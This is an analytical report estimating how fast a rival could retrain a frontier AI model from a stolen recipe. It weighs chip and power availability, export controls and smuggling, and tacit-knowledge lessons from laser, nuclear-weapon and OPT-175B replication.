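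The 5e26 FLOP for the reference run already include reinforcement learning, so adding eight or nine weeks to its 84 days would count some of the work twice. If half of the FLOP were pretraining, that half would take 42 days on 200,000 H100s, about the size of the cluster that IT之家 says xAI used for Grok 4. Reinforcement learning would use the other half, which would also take 42 days of chip time at a utilisation of 0.35. That fits within the eight or nine weeks SpaceXAI seems to have needed, and allowing the full eight or nine weeks would bring the total to about 100 days. At a utilisation of 0.10, reinforcement learning alone would take 146 days, and the total would be about 190.

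On 100,000 chips, the same assumptions give roughly 170 to 380 days, because the chip time for reinforcement learning then exceeds nine weeks even at the higher utilisation. These totals exclude interruptions.

A rival that wanted the model only for its own use could save some time by skipping the public launch. OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 from June to July 2026 after requests from the US government, which was worried about misuse, according to CNA. A government that had trained a copy in secret, or a thief who had taken the weights, would not need to wait for permission to use the model.

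## How soon can a rival get the chips, power and data centre?

A leading AI company could probably free enough chips for the reference run within weeks, because at good utilisation the run needs between a tenth and a third of the capacity the company already uses. A rich newcomer would have to rent chips or build a data centre. Renting can take about a month if an owner has a large block of chips to spare, while building has taken from eight months to more than two years. Chinese rivals are short of chips, not buildings or electricity, because US export controls limit their purchases of the best chips. The largest known sites in China could still finish the run in roughly four to seven months if they did nothing else.

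### What the reference run needs

Finishing 5e26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 186,000 H100s at a utilisation of 0.35, or 433,000 at 0.15. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates Nvidia's newer GB200 at about 2.5 H100s, so 73,500 GB200s, or roughly 1,000 racks, could replace the 186,000 H100s.

The best guide to the electricity needed is Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI opened in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that in February 2025 it held 200,000 H100s and H200s and had 278 megawatts of power for its computing equipment alone. At that ratio, 186,000 chips need about 260 megawatts. OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* gives a rounder 300 megawatts for the site, which would raise the estimate to 280. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50%, which would bring the 260 megawatts to between 310 and 390 for the whole site.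 For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

The table applies the ratios from three sites to the reference run. Colossus 2 is xAI's second, larger site in Memphis, and Horinger is a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, northern China.

| Site and chips | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Megawatts for 186,000 | Megawatts for 433,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (Nvidia H100, H200) | 1.4 | 260 | 600 |
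| Colossus 2 (Nvidia B200, B300) | 0.85 | 160 | 370 |
| Horinger (Huawei Ascend 910C, 910B) | 2.1 | 390 | 910 |

These figures are for IT power and are based on Epoch AI's estimates for each site. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the power estimates in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Who already has that much hardware

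When Colossus 1 reached 200,000 chips in February 2025, it was the largest AI data centre in the world. According to Epoch AI, the record size has doubled every seven months since it opened. Epoch's list of large sites includes 18 that reach 186,000 H100-equivalents by early October 2026, though some of the latest entries are projections. Seventeen are in the United States and one is in Malaysia.

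No Chinese site on the list is big enough. The largest, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, has had about 130,000 H100-equivalents since January 2026. Horinger has 81,000, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Companies also have more than one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity the five largest AI developers used at the end of 2025, counting both owned and rented chips. The last two columns show how much of that capacity the reference run would use.

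| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share for 186,000 | Share for 433,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 12% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 16% | 36% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 19% | 43% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 30% | 70% |

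The OpenAI figure is fairly reliable. It is based on the company's own statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is based on an OpenAI memo to investors, so it is a competitor's guess and may be biased.

All five fleets have probably grown since then, so the shares are likely smaller now. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

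Many other companies also hold chips, and together they had at least half of the world's capacity. The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total, including some Google and Amazon chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million by the end of 2025.

### Moving chips from other work

A rival that already runs a large fleet of chips would not need to buy more. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its users, so it had roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. The reference run would take about a fifth of those for three months. Customers would not be affected, but researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, which might delay the company's own next model. At the rental prices used earlier, the chip time is worth $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. That is 6 to 12% of the nearly $10 billion that Epoch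 AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

SpaceXAI has less spare capacity. At a utilisation of 0.15, it would have had to give the run 70% of its 2025 fleet, leaving little for its own research or its customers.

A rival with enough chips may still be unable to train on them, because most of the chips need to be in one place or in a few nearby buildings. xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 in February 2025, so at least one company has worked at close to the required scale on a single site.

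Some fleets also mix incompatible chips. Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. By late 2025 it had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, at one campus in Indiana. That is more than enough for the reference run, but a stolen training program written for Nvidia GPUs would need a great deal of rewriting to run well on Trainium.

Developers can't reassign all the chips they pay for, either. Some of the chips that run their models belong to cloud companies that sell access under their own brands, and Epoch AI notes that the developer may be unable to move these to research.

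The rival can use fairly old chips. Epoch AI finds that companies keep using recent chip designs to train the ten largest models of the day for a median of 3.9 years after the chips' release. This slightly overstates how long the chips are used, because companies publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. Older chips need more space and electricity for the same arithmetic, but a company that has kept them already has the space and electricity they need.

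Clearing a site mostly means ending or moving the jobs on it and copying in the training data, which should take days or weeks. For a leading developer with the right kind of chips, the slowest step is therefore the training run, not getting the hardware.

### Renting from a cloud company

The fastest large rental on record came in May 2026, when SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The companies announced the agreement on 6 May and promised access within the month, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June. If so, Anthropic gained about 276,000 H100-equivalents less than a month after the announcement. That is enough to complete the reference run in roughly 60 days. The negotiations before the announcement may have taken much longer.

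*Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, reports from SpaceX's stock market filing that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. A rival that needed only 186,000 H100s would pay $200 million to $400 million a month at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. It might have trouble renting them for just three months, because owners would prefer a tenant that stays for years.

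Colossus 1 was an unusually easy case. The chips were already running, and their owner had just decided to rent out part of its capacity, including to competitors. Most large blocks of chips are already rented. OpenAI reportedly rents mainly on long-term contracts, which tie up the chips for several years. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper's summary of *Financial Times* reporting, describes rising rental prices in China.

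A rival that can't find a free block has to reserve one that a cloud company is still building. Supply is growing fast enough for this to work. Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, eleven times what the reference run needs. The cloud company CoreWeave had 40,000 H100-equivalents at its site in Denton, Texas, at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected the site to have 250,000 six months later. But buyers reserve most such capacity before it exists, so a newcomer could wait six months or a year.

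The owner of rented chips would also see how much the rival was renting, what it paid and perhaps who it was, and could cut it off. For a rich company without its own chips, the slowest step is usually finding an owner with one large block to spare. If it rented several smaller blocks in different cities instead, it would have to slow the training run down to allow for the distance between them.

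### Building a site

Building a data centre makes sense only for a rival that wants the hardware for more than one run. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 had cost $10.5 billion by the time it held 200,000 chips, and that the first cluster at Colossus 2 cost $9.1 billion for 278,000 H100-equivalents. At those rates, a site big enough for the reference run would cost $6 billion to $10 billion, about ten times as much as renting the chip time.

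Here is how long five sites have taken, or should take, to reach the size the run needs:

| Site | First recorded work | Reached about 186,000 H100-equivalents | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | February 2025 | 10 |
| CoreWeave, Denton | December 2024 | June 2026 (projected) | 18 |
| Google, Fort Wayne | September 2024 | December 2026 (projected) | 27 |
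| Huawei, Horinger | October 2023 | After February 2028 | More than 52 |

The start date for Denton and Fort Wayne is that of Epoch AI's first entry for each site. Neither site had working chips then, but construction may have begun earlier.

#### The building

xAI saved months by starting with existing buildings. It put Colossus 1 into a former Electrolux factory, where work began on 24 April 2024. By 2 September the site had 100,000 H100s. That is about the 122 days that OODA Loop gives for the project, but the second 100,000 took more than five months longer. A rival that read "122 days" as the time needed for 200,000 chips would be wrong by a factor of about two and a half.

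xAI bought the million-square-foot warehouse for Colossus 2 in March 2025. The work was fast, but reports at the time overstated its speed. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, citing SemiAnalysis, reported that 200 megawatts were running after six months and that a gigawatt was possible three months later. The satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) show enough cooling for 200 megawatts in early September, but workers had not fully connected the gas turbines, and Epoch AI dates the first working cluster to October. In January 2026 Musk announced that the site had passed a gigawatt, according to the news site 24.kg. Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 239 megawatts then and 946 in June. The gap between the two January figures is far too large for cooling and other overhead to explain.

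Most projects take longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Individual sites take from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI figures cited by the property news site GlobeSt (2026). Világgazdaság reports that new data centres usually take 12 to 18 months in China and 18 to 24 months in the United States.

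Part of this time comes after the builders finish the shell. When Epoch AI can see a roof but no sign of operation, it allows 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A rival can order chips during construction and doesn't need them until near the end, but Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service six weeks to six months after Nvidia records the sale.

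#### The electricity

In much of the United States, connecting a data centre to the grid takes longer than constructing it. Cleanview reports waits of more than five years in Virginia and in the area served by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. Utilities told xAI it would wait years for power for its first cluster, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran its first chips within about four months.

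Colossus 1 had 150 megawatts of grid power by May 2025 and now has 300, which let xAI remove many of the turbines. During the changeover, xAI removed some of the site's cooling units before a third substation was ready, and Epoch AI estimates that the site's capacity fell from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 between September and November 2025. A rival in the middle of a training run would have lost about a quarter of its speed during those weeks.

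xAI's Colossus 2 still had no grid power in May 2026. About 59 turbines at a former power station across the state line in Mississippi supplied up to 1.3 gigawatts. The state let xAI run the trailer-mounted turbines for a year without a permit, and civil rights and environmental groups sued in April 2026. In May the groups asked a court for an emergency order to stop the turbines, and xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

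Another rival may find this harder to copy. SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines, and xAI accounts for 67% of the order book of its main turbine supplier, Solaris. 24.kg reports that xAI had also ordered a power plant abroad because American suppliers had too few available. A rival that wanted 300 megawatts quickly would be bidding against buyers like these, and might have to take a site that already has a large grid connection, wherever it is.

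For a rival building in the United States, electricity is generally the slowest step. A wealthy government could shorten the wait by giving its own project priority on the grid. None of this work depends on the recipe, so a state or company that expects to train large models anyway may have its site half built when it obtains the recipe. Only the remaining construction time would then count towards the retraining time.

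### Rivals under export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department extended its licensing rules to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell China the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, and similar chips from AMD. The Russian technology site ServerNews lists the conditions in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, its account of research on Chinese access to compute. The exporter must show that the sale does not come at the expense of American buyers, the customer must set up its own compliance procedures, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States.

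How much this helps a rival depends on how many licences Washington grants. The Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes loosening the controls, calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could make before 2028 or 2029. The reference run needs about 6% as many chips, so a single large licence would be enough.

#### Smuggled chips

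Chip smuggling has been large, but it is not clear that any one buyer has obtained enough chips for a whole cluster. The *Financial Times*, cited by Epoch AI, estimated smuggling at more than $1 billion between April and July 2025. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China.

Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, thinks its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low, because it covers only six months of records and only chips named in the documents.

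At Colossus 1's full cost of about $52,500 per chip, $3 billion would pay for 57,000 H100s. Servers alone cost less per chip, though smugglers charge more than Nvidia. The chips were also split among many buyers, and assembling 186,000 smuggled chips in one place would be slow and conspicuous.

#### Rented chips abroad

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that they have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, ServerNews reports. The institute puts China's total, including rented, imported, smuggled and domestically made chips, at 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. One reference run would take 19% of the rented capacity in 2026, or 4% of the total.

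Some developers already train models abroad. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips there to build models, and planned to take the results home (cited in Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. Epoch AI lists only one site outside the United States with room for the reference run. It is in Nusajaya, Malaysia, and had about 280,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026. The list doesn't name the site's user.

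Renting chips from cloud companies is the quickest route for a Chinese rival, which could in principle move as fast as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, but it is also the easiest route to close. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how Chinese customers use rented chips unless it makes cloud companies identify them. The Institute for Progress wants tighter limits on foreign cloud access, and another Washington group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants stricter checks on customers' identity and ownership.

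#### Chinese chips

Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand in China. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, gave this as the reason in September 2026 for not expanding fully into foreign markets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. ServerNews cites an Epoch AI estimate that the chips Huawei makes this year will have less than 4% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia ships.

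Memory is the main obstacle. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. That ratio should fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computation out of each gigabyte as Huawei does, up from almost three times now. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

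Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) counts 81,000 by August 2026 and projects 141,000 in early 2028, when a sixth numbered building should open. Each building has taken about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, which is slow for China.

Electricity is plentiful by comparison. Inner Mongolia had 117 gigawatts of wind power by June 2026, and electricity in the city of Ulanqab costs about 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price in Beijing. The Chinese sites need the surplus because their chips are less efficient. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, which draws on SemiAnalysis, Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site with the same power does 40% as much computing.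 The figures for Horinger and Colossus 2 in the first table differ by the same factor.

Slower chips lengthen the training run in proportion, unless the rival can add more of them. The table shows how long the reference run would take on the largest Chinese clusters of known or planned size, if each did nothing else. The DeepSeek row is based on the 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips the company reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia, each with about half the 8-bit speed of an H100.

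| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Days at utilisation 0.35 | Days at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger (August 2026) | 81,000 | 206 | 481 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei (January 2026) | 130,000 | 129 | 300 |
| Huawei, Wuhu (planned, December 2027) | 151,000 | 111 | 258 |
| Huawei, Horinger (planned, early 2028) | 141,000 | 119 | 276 |
| DeepSeek (planned, no firm date) | 81,000 | 206 | 481 |

The right-hand column may be closer to the truth for a first run on Huawei chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The chips can also perform worse than their specifications suggest. By Huawei's own figures, the Ascend 910C has 76% of an H100's performance, but it managed about 60% in DeepSeek's tests of running a finished model, according to Tom's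 Hardware. A rival would need about 245,000 of them at 76% and 310,000 at 60%, and a larger cluster would break down more often.

Chinese companies are nevertheless starting to train on domestic hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that a group led by Huawei used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Even if it is true, the reference run would need a cluster of 910Cs about five times as large.

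TechNode (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek intends to use the 160,000 Huawei chips to serve users and has no current plans to train on them, and that the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site should begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028.

For a Chinese company that has to use chips inside China, the slowest step is getting enough of them into one place. Alibaba and Huawei have done so, but could use the chips for little else during the training run. A smaller company might wait more than a year for an allocation. A government that treated retraining the model as urgent could order a large owner to hand over its cluster, cutting the wait to the weeks needed to clear the site. States under similar export controls without their own chip industry would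 depend entirely on smuggling and foreign clouds.

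## Can a written recipe be followed without the people who wrote it?

A team that has already trained large models could probably follow a detailed written recipe without help from the people who wrote it, though this would probably take one to three extra months. A team without that experience might need six months to a year more. Much of the skill in a large training run is knowing how to fix problems, and few teams write all of that down. Having the original training code and a few experienced recruits would remove most of the delay. These figures are judgements based on older cases of people copying difficult technology and on the few training runs whose engineers published what went wrong.

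### Laboratories that copied a laser

Sociologists call this kind of skill tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition, in which explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. Most people who ride a bicycle could not explain how, and nobody teaches children to ride by giving them a long list of instructions.

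In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied physicists trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had built the first one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later staff at the North American laboratories that the knowledge had come from.

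Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser, or had hired someone who knew how to build it. Collins drew twelve links through which the knowledge passed between laboratories, and four of them involved a person moving for a long period. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always gave enough to prove the work had been done but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

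Some scientists held details back, but often they did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, along with the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that talking to the others could have saved the first laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000. A training recipe can mislead in the same way, because it lists hundreds of settings and seldom shows which ones a rival could change without harm.

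In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, Collins added that nobody succeeded in building a laser if their informant was a middleman who had not built one himself. A spy who passes on a developer's documents is usually such a middleman.

Collins did not claim that copying from paper was impossible. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so a capable group could succeed largely by its own efforts. The sample was also small, and lasers have to be made by hand, so no two are identical, unlike copies of a computer program.

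### Copying a bomb from a diagram

Nuclear weapons are a useful comparison because some of the countries that copied them had unusually complete instructions. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing these weapons depends on skill that documents do not convey. They drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff and on the histories of national weapons programmes.

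In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team was already working on its own design but decided that a copy would be safer. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the project, asked for 70 people to start the design laboratory but eventually needed many times that number. According to Khariton, Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The hardest problems were practical, such as casting large blocks of explosive without flaws and setting them off at the same instant.

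More than twenty British scientists worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory when they came home. Britain still took five years to copy the bomb, and its designers changed the core along the way. The returning scientists had not worked on every part of the project, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb it had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master one part of it.

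These durations are a poor guide to retraining a model. Each country had to produce its own plutonium or uranium while it worked on the bomb, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore rule out any conclusion like "it takes x months or years". Some of the designers they interviewed may also have stressed human judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, although colleagues who supported a ban did not deny that judgement was important.

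American nuclear weapons designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new designer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put the necessary knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. The study also describes how Iraq bought furnaces, an explosives press and high-speed cameras from Western companies, and collected the published literature and relevant software. Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff. A rival that rents a large cluster and downloads open-source training software could also be held back by a lack of skilled staff.

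When the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, both failed, partly because it had deliberately chosen a different design. A rival that has to replace part of a training recipe, for example because it owns different chips, can also be less sure that the recipe will work.

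Experience with atomic bombs seems to have made hydrogen bombs easier to copy. Of the four countries that moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb after the United States, three did so faster than the Americans had. The designers also seemed more confident that written knowledge was enough for the hydrogen bomb than for the atomic bomb. If AI is similar, a company that has already trained several large models would get far more out of a leaked document than a newcomer would.

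A well-known experiment points the other way. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested whether three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified information. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* reports that they did. They never had to build it, however, and most of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes came in the building. MacKenzie and Spinardi also wrote in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research ruled out people willing to take short cuts putting together a crude device reasonably quickly.

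### What went wrong with a published design

Language models provide a more direct test. OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and main settings in 2020, and Meta later built OPT-175B to replicate it. Meta largely followed GPT-3's design and settings, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022, *OPT*). It also published its training code and its engineers' daily log of the run so that other researchers could build on the work more easily (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*).

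Meta's OPT-175B training run began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, estimates from the published figures that the cluster was training for 52 to 59% of that period. At the speed Meta reported, the computation would have taken about 33 days, but the run lasted 56 days by one count and 63 by another. The reported speed was the highest the chips reached, so if their average speed was lower, the cluster was training for more of the period than Lockwood estimates.

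Hardware failures caused much of the delay. Zhang and colleagues attribute at least 35 manual restarts to them, and estimate that the software restarted the run automatically more than 70 times. At each manual restart, engineers paused the run and tested the machines to find the faulty ones. They took more than 100 machines out of service in two months. The cluster had 992 chips, or 124 machines if each held eight.

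The other main problem was that the training error sometimes jumped and kept rising. Meta kept the weights in a 16-bit number format, which cannot represent very small numbers. To stop small corrections from turning into zeros, the software multiplied the error by a factor before working backwards through the network, then divided by it afterwards. When the results became too large for the format, the software lowered the factor. Zhang and colleagues noticed that during these jumps the factor collapsed to zero, while the outputs of the network's last layer became very large.

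They learned to treat these two measurements as warning signs. When the error jumped, they went back to a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and the last layer's outputs shrank afterward. They then lowered the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move in each step, and continued. Early in the run, they also tightened the limit on the size of a single correction from 1.0 to 0.3. Some other attempts failed. For example, they tried a simpler training algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back.

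Copying OPT's final learning-rate schedule from the paper would help a rival less than knowing the rule for choosing a restart point, because the error would not jump at the same points in a new run on different machines. The rule fits in a sentence or two, but Meta's engineers had to work it out during the run because GPT-3's published settings did not include instructions for handling unstable training.

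Small test runs might not have revealed these problems. According to the abstract of a talk on OPT-175B at the engineering conference @Scale, the project's lessons include the limits of applying results from small experiments to larger ones, and the numerical problems that can appear midway through a run.

The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on most tests when neither was given worked examples, and fell behind when both were. Meta used different training data, which may explain some of the difference. On one reading test, Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even by querying GPT-3 itself, and concluded that OpenAI had probably run the test differently. A rival with a written recipe may also have trouble telling whether its copy is worse than the original or was only tested differently.

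### What later teams wrote down, and what they left out

Engineers have since turned much of what Meta learned by hand into software and teaching material. Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, but software recovered from about 99% of them without help. On OPT-175B, engineers had to handle roughly a third of hardware-caused restarts themselves. DeepSeek-V4's training software also handled jumps in the training error, which Meta's engineers had dealt with by hand.

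Lockwood's *LLM training at scale* cites a paper describing ByteDance's entire infrastructure for training on more than 10,000 chips. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) collects public logbooks from large runs and recommends them as one of the best ways to learn how to deal with unstable training. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (August 2026) is a lesson for people who know supercomputers but may never have trained a language model. It covers checkpoints, automatic restarts and shared storage, with practical advice from runs on the laboratory's own machines. A newcomer in 2026 therefore has far more written help than Meta had in 2021.

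Published recipes still tend to leave out the same four kinds of detail:

| Part of the work | What a recipe usually gives | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Sources, proportions, how duplicates were removed | The filtering code, and the reasons for dropping particular material |
| Numerical stability | Number formats and the learning-rate schedule | Which warning signs to watch, and what to do when they appear |
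| Failure recovery | A description of checkpoints and restarts | Software that fits the rival's own machines, network and storage |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | The algorithm and the broad subject areas | The tasks, the scoring programs, and the faults found in both |

The OPT paper, one of the more open ones, illustrates the first row. Zhang and colleagues name the sources they kept and give the threshold at which they treated two documents as duplicates. They also dropped parts of one large collection because these made a small test model unstable or were "otherwise deemed unsuitable", but they do not explain the second reason. The paper mentions "ad-hoc" clean-up of spaces and line breaks without describing it, so a rival that wanted the same data would have to guess at some of the steps.

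A written recipe can include a setting but omit that it was chosen to work around a fault, so readers may mistake it for a free choice. OPT uses a simple activation function called ReLU. According to pushpendre's *Lessons from OPT logbook*, Meta could not get an alternative, swish, to work well with mixed number formats. A rival that read only the architecture might switch to swish, expecting a harmless improvement, and then spend weeks finding out why training had become unstable.

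A written recipe probably leaves out the most in reinforcement learning. If a scoring program accepts a wrong answer, the model learns to give wrong answers of that kind, and the fault may become visible only then. Someone has to read the model's answers, find the trick and repair the task. A document could list the final tasks, but thousands of them would be a dataset, which is larger and harder to leak than a description. Without those tasks, a rival has to repeat the training, inspection and repair.

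### What code and recruits can carry

The laser and bomb examples overstate the difficulty for a rival that has stolen the training code as well as the documents. Unlike a machinist's skill, a training program can be copied, and it does the same arithmetic for anyone who runs it on the same chips. Its configuration files hold the exact settings for every stage, including those nobody thought worth mentioning in a report. The data filters and scoring programs are also code, so a rival could steal them as well. The comments and change history may also show what the team tried and gave up.

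Code is less helpful when the rival's machines differ from the original developer's. A program that finds faulty machines may rely on the developer's monitoring tools, and one that spreads work across chips may be written for a particular network. The rival's engineers would have to work out which assumptions no longer hold. Collins's physicists visited or telephoned someone at this point, but a rival with stolen code can't ask the people who wrote it.

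A rival can hire the people who wrote the recipe. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much because they spread so easily by word of mouth. He also observes that staff move between AI companies all the time and take secrets with them. A recruit is more useful than a document because the rival can ask them new questions as problems come up.

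Developers can limit how much any one employee knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, giving each person access only to what their work requires. At the higher security levels, this reduces the number of people with complete knowledge. The experts they consulted rated human channels as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading intelligence agencies. If a developer compartmentalised strictly, a rival would have to recruit people from several teams to cover a whole training run. Britain similarly had to piece together what its scientists had seen at Los Alamos.

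Retraining a model may take far fewer people than training it the first time. In a recorded conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff who had worked on GPT-4.5 how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, estimated five to ten people. The original GPT-4 had 284 contributors, and GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people. Paino's estimate had some support, because OpenAI had already used methods from the GPT-4.5 project to train another model of GPT-4's class with a much smaller team.

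Altman was asking about OpenAI's own staff, who had the company's current software, its clusters, everything it had learned since GPT-4 and tools it had improved for two more years. Paino's estimate therefore does not mean that any ten engineers with the recipe could do the same. It is a lower limit on the number of people a rival would need, and is most relevant to a rival that has the code and can recruit the right staff. Ten people would be 1% of the roughly 1,000 who, by Dean's estimate, know a leading company's secrets, but knowing the secrets does not mean someone has kept a large run going.

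Daniel Selsam, another participant in the conversation, said that learning that someone else has done something makes it much easier to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi found the same with nuclear weapons. Before 1945, French, German and Soviet physicists were much less confident than their British and American colleagues that a bomb was feasible, and their governments would not commit comparable resources. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union could commit fully to a project it knew would work. It also knew that plutonium was enough for a bomb, so it did not have to race to produce enriched uranium at the same time.

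A recipe also helps a rival interpret disappointing early results. The original team could not know whether such a result meant that the design was wrong. A rival that knows the design worked can look for a fault in its own code or data instead of starting again with a new idea.

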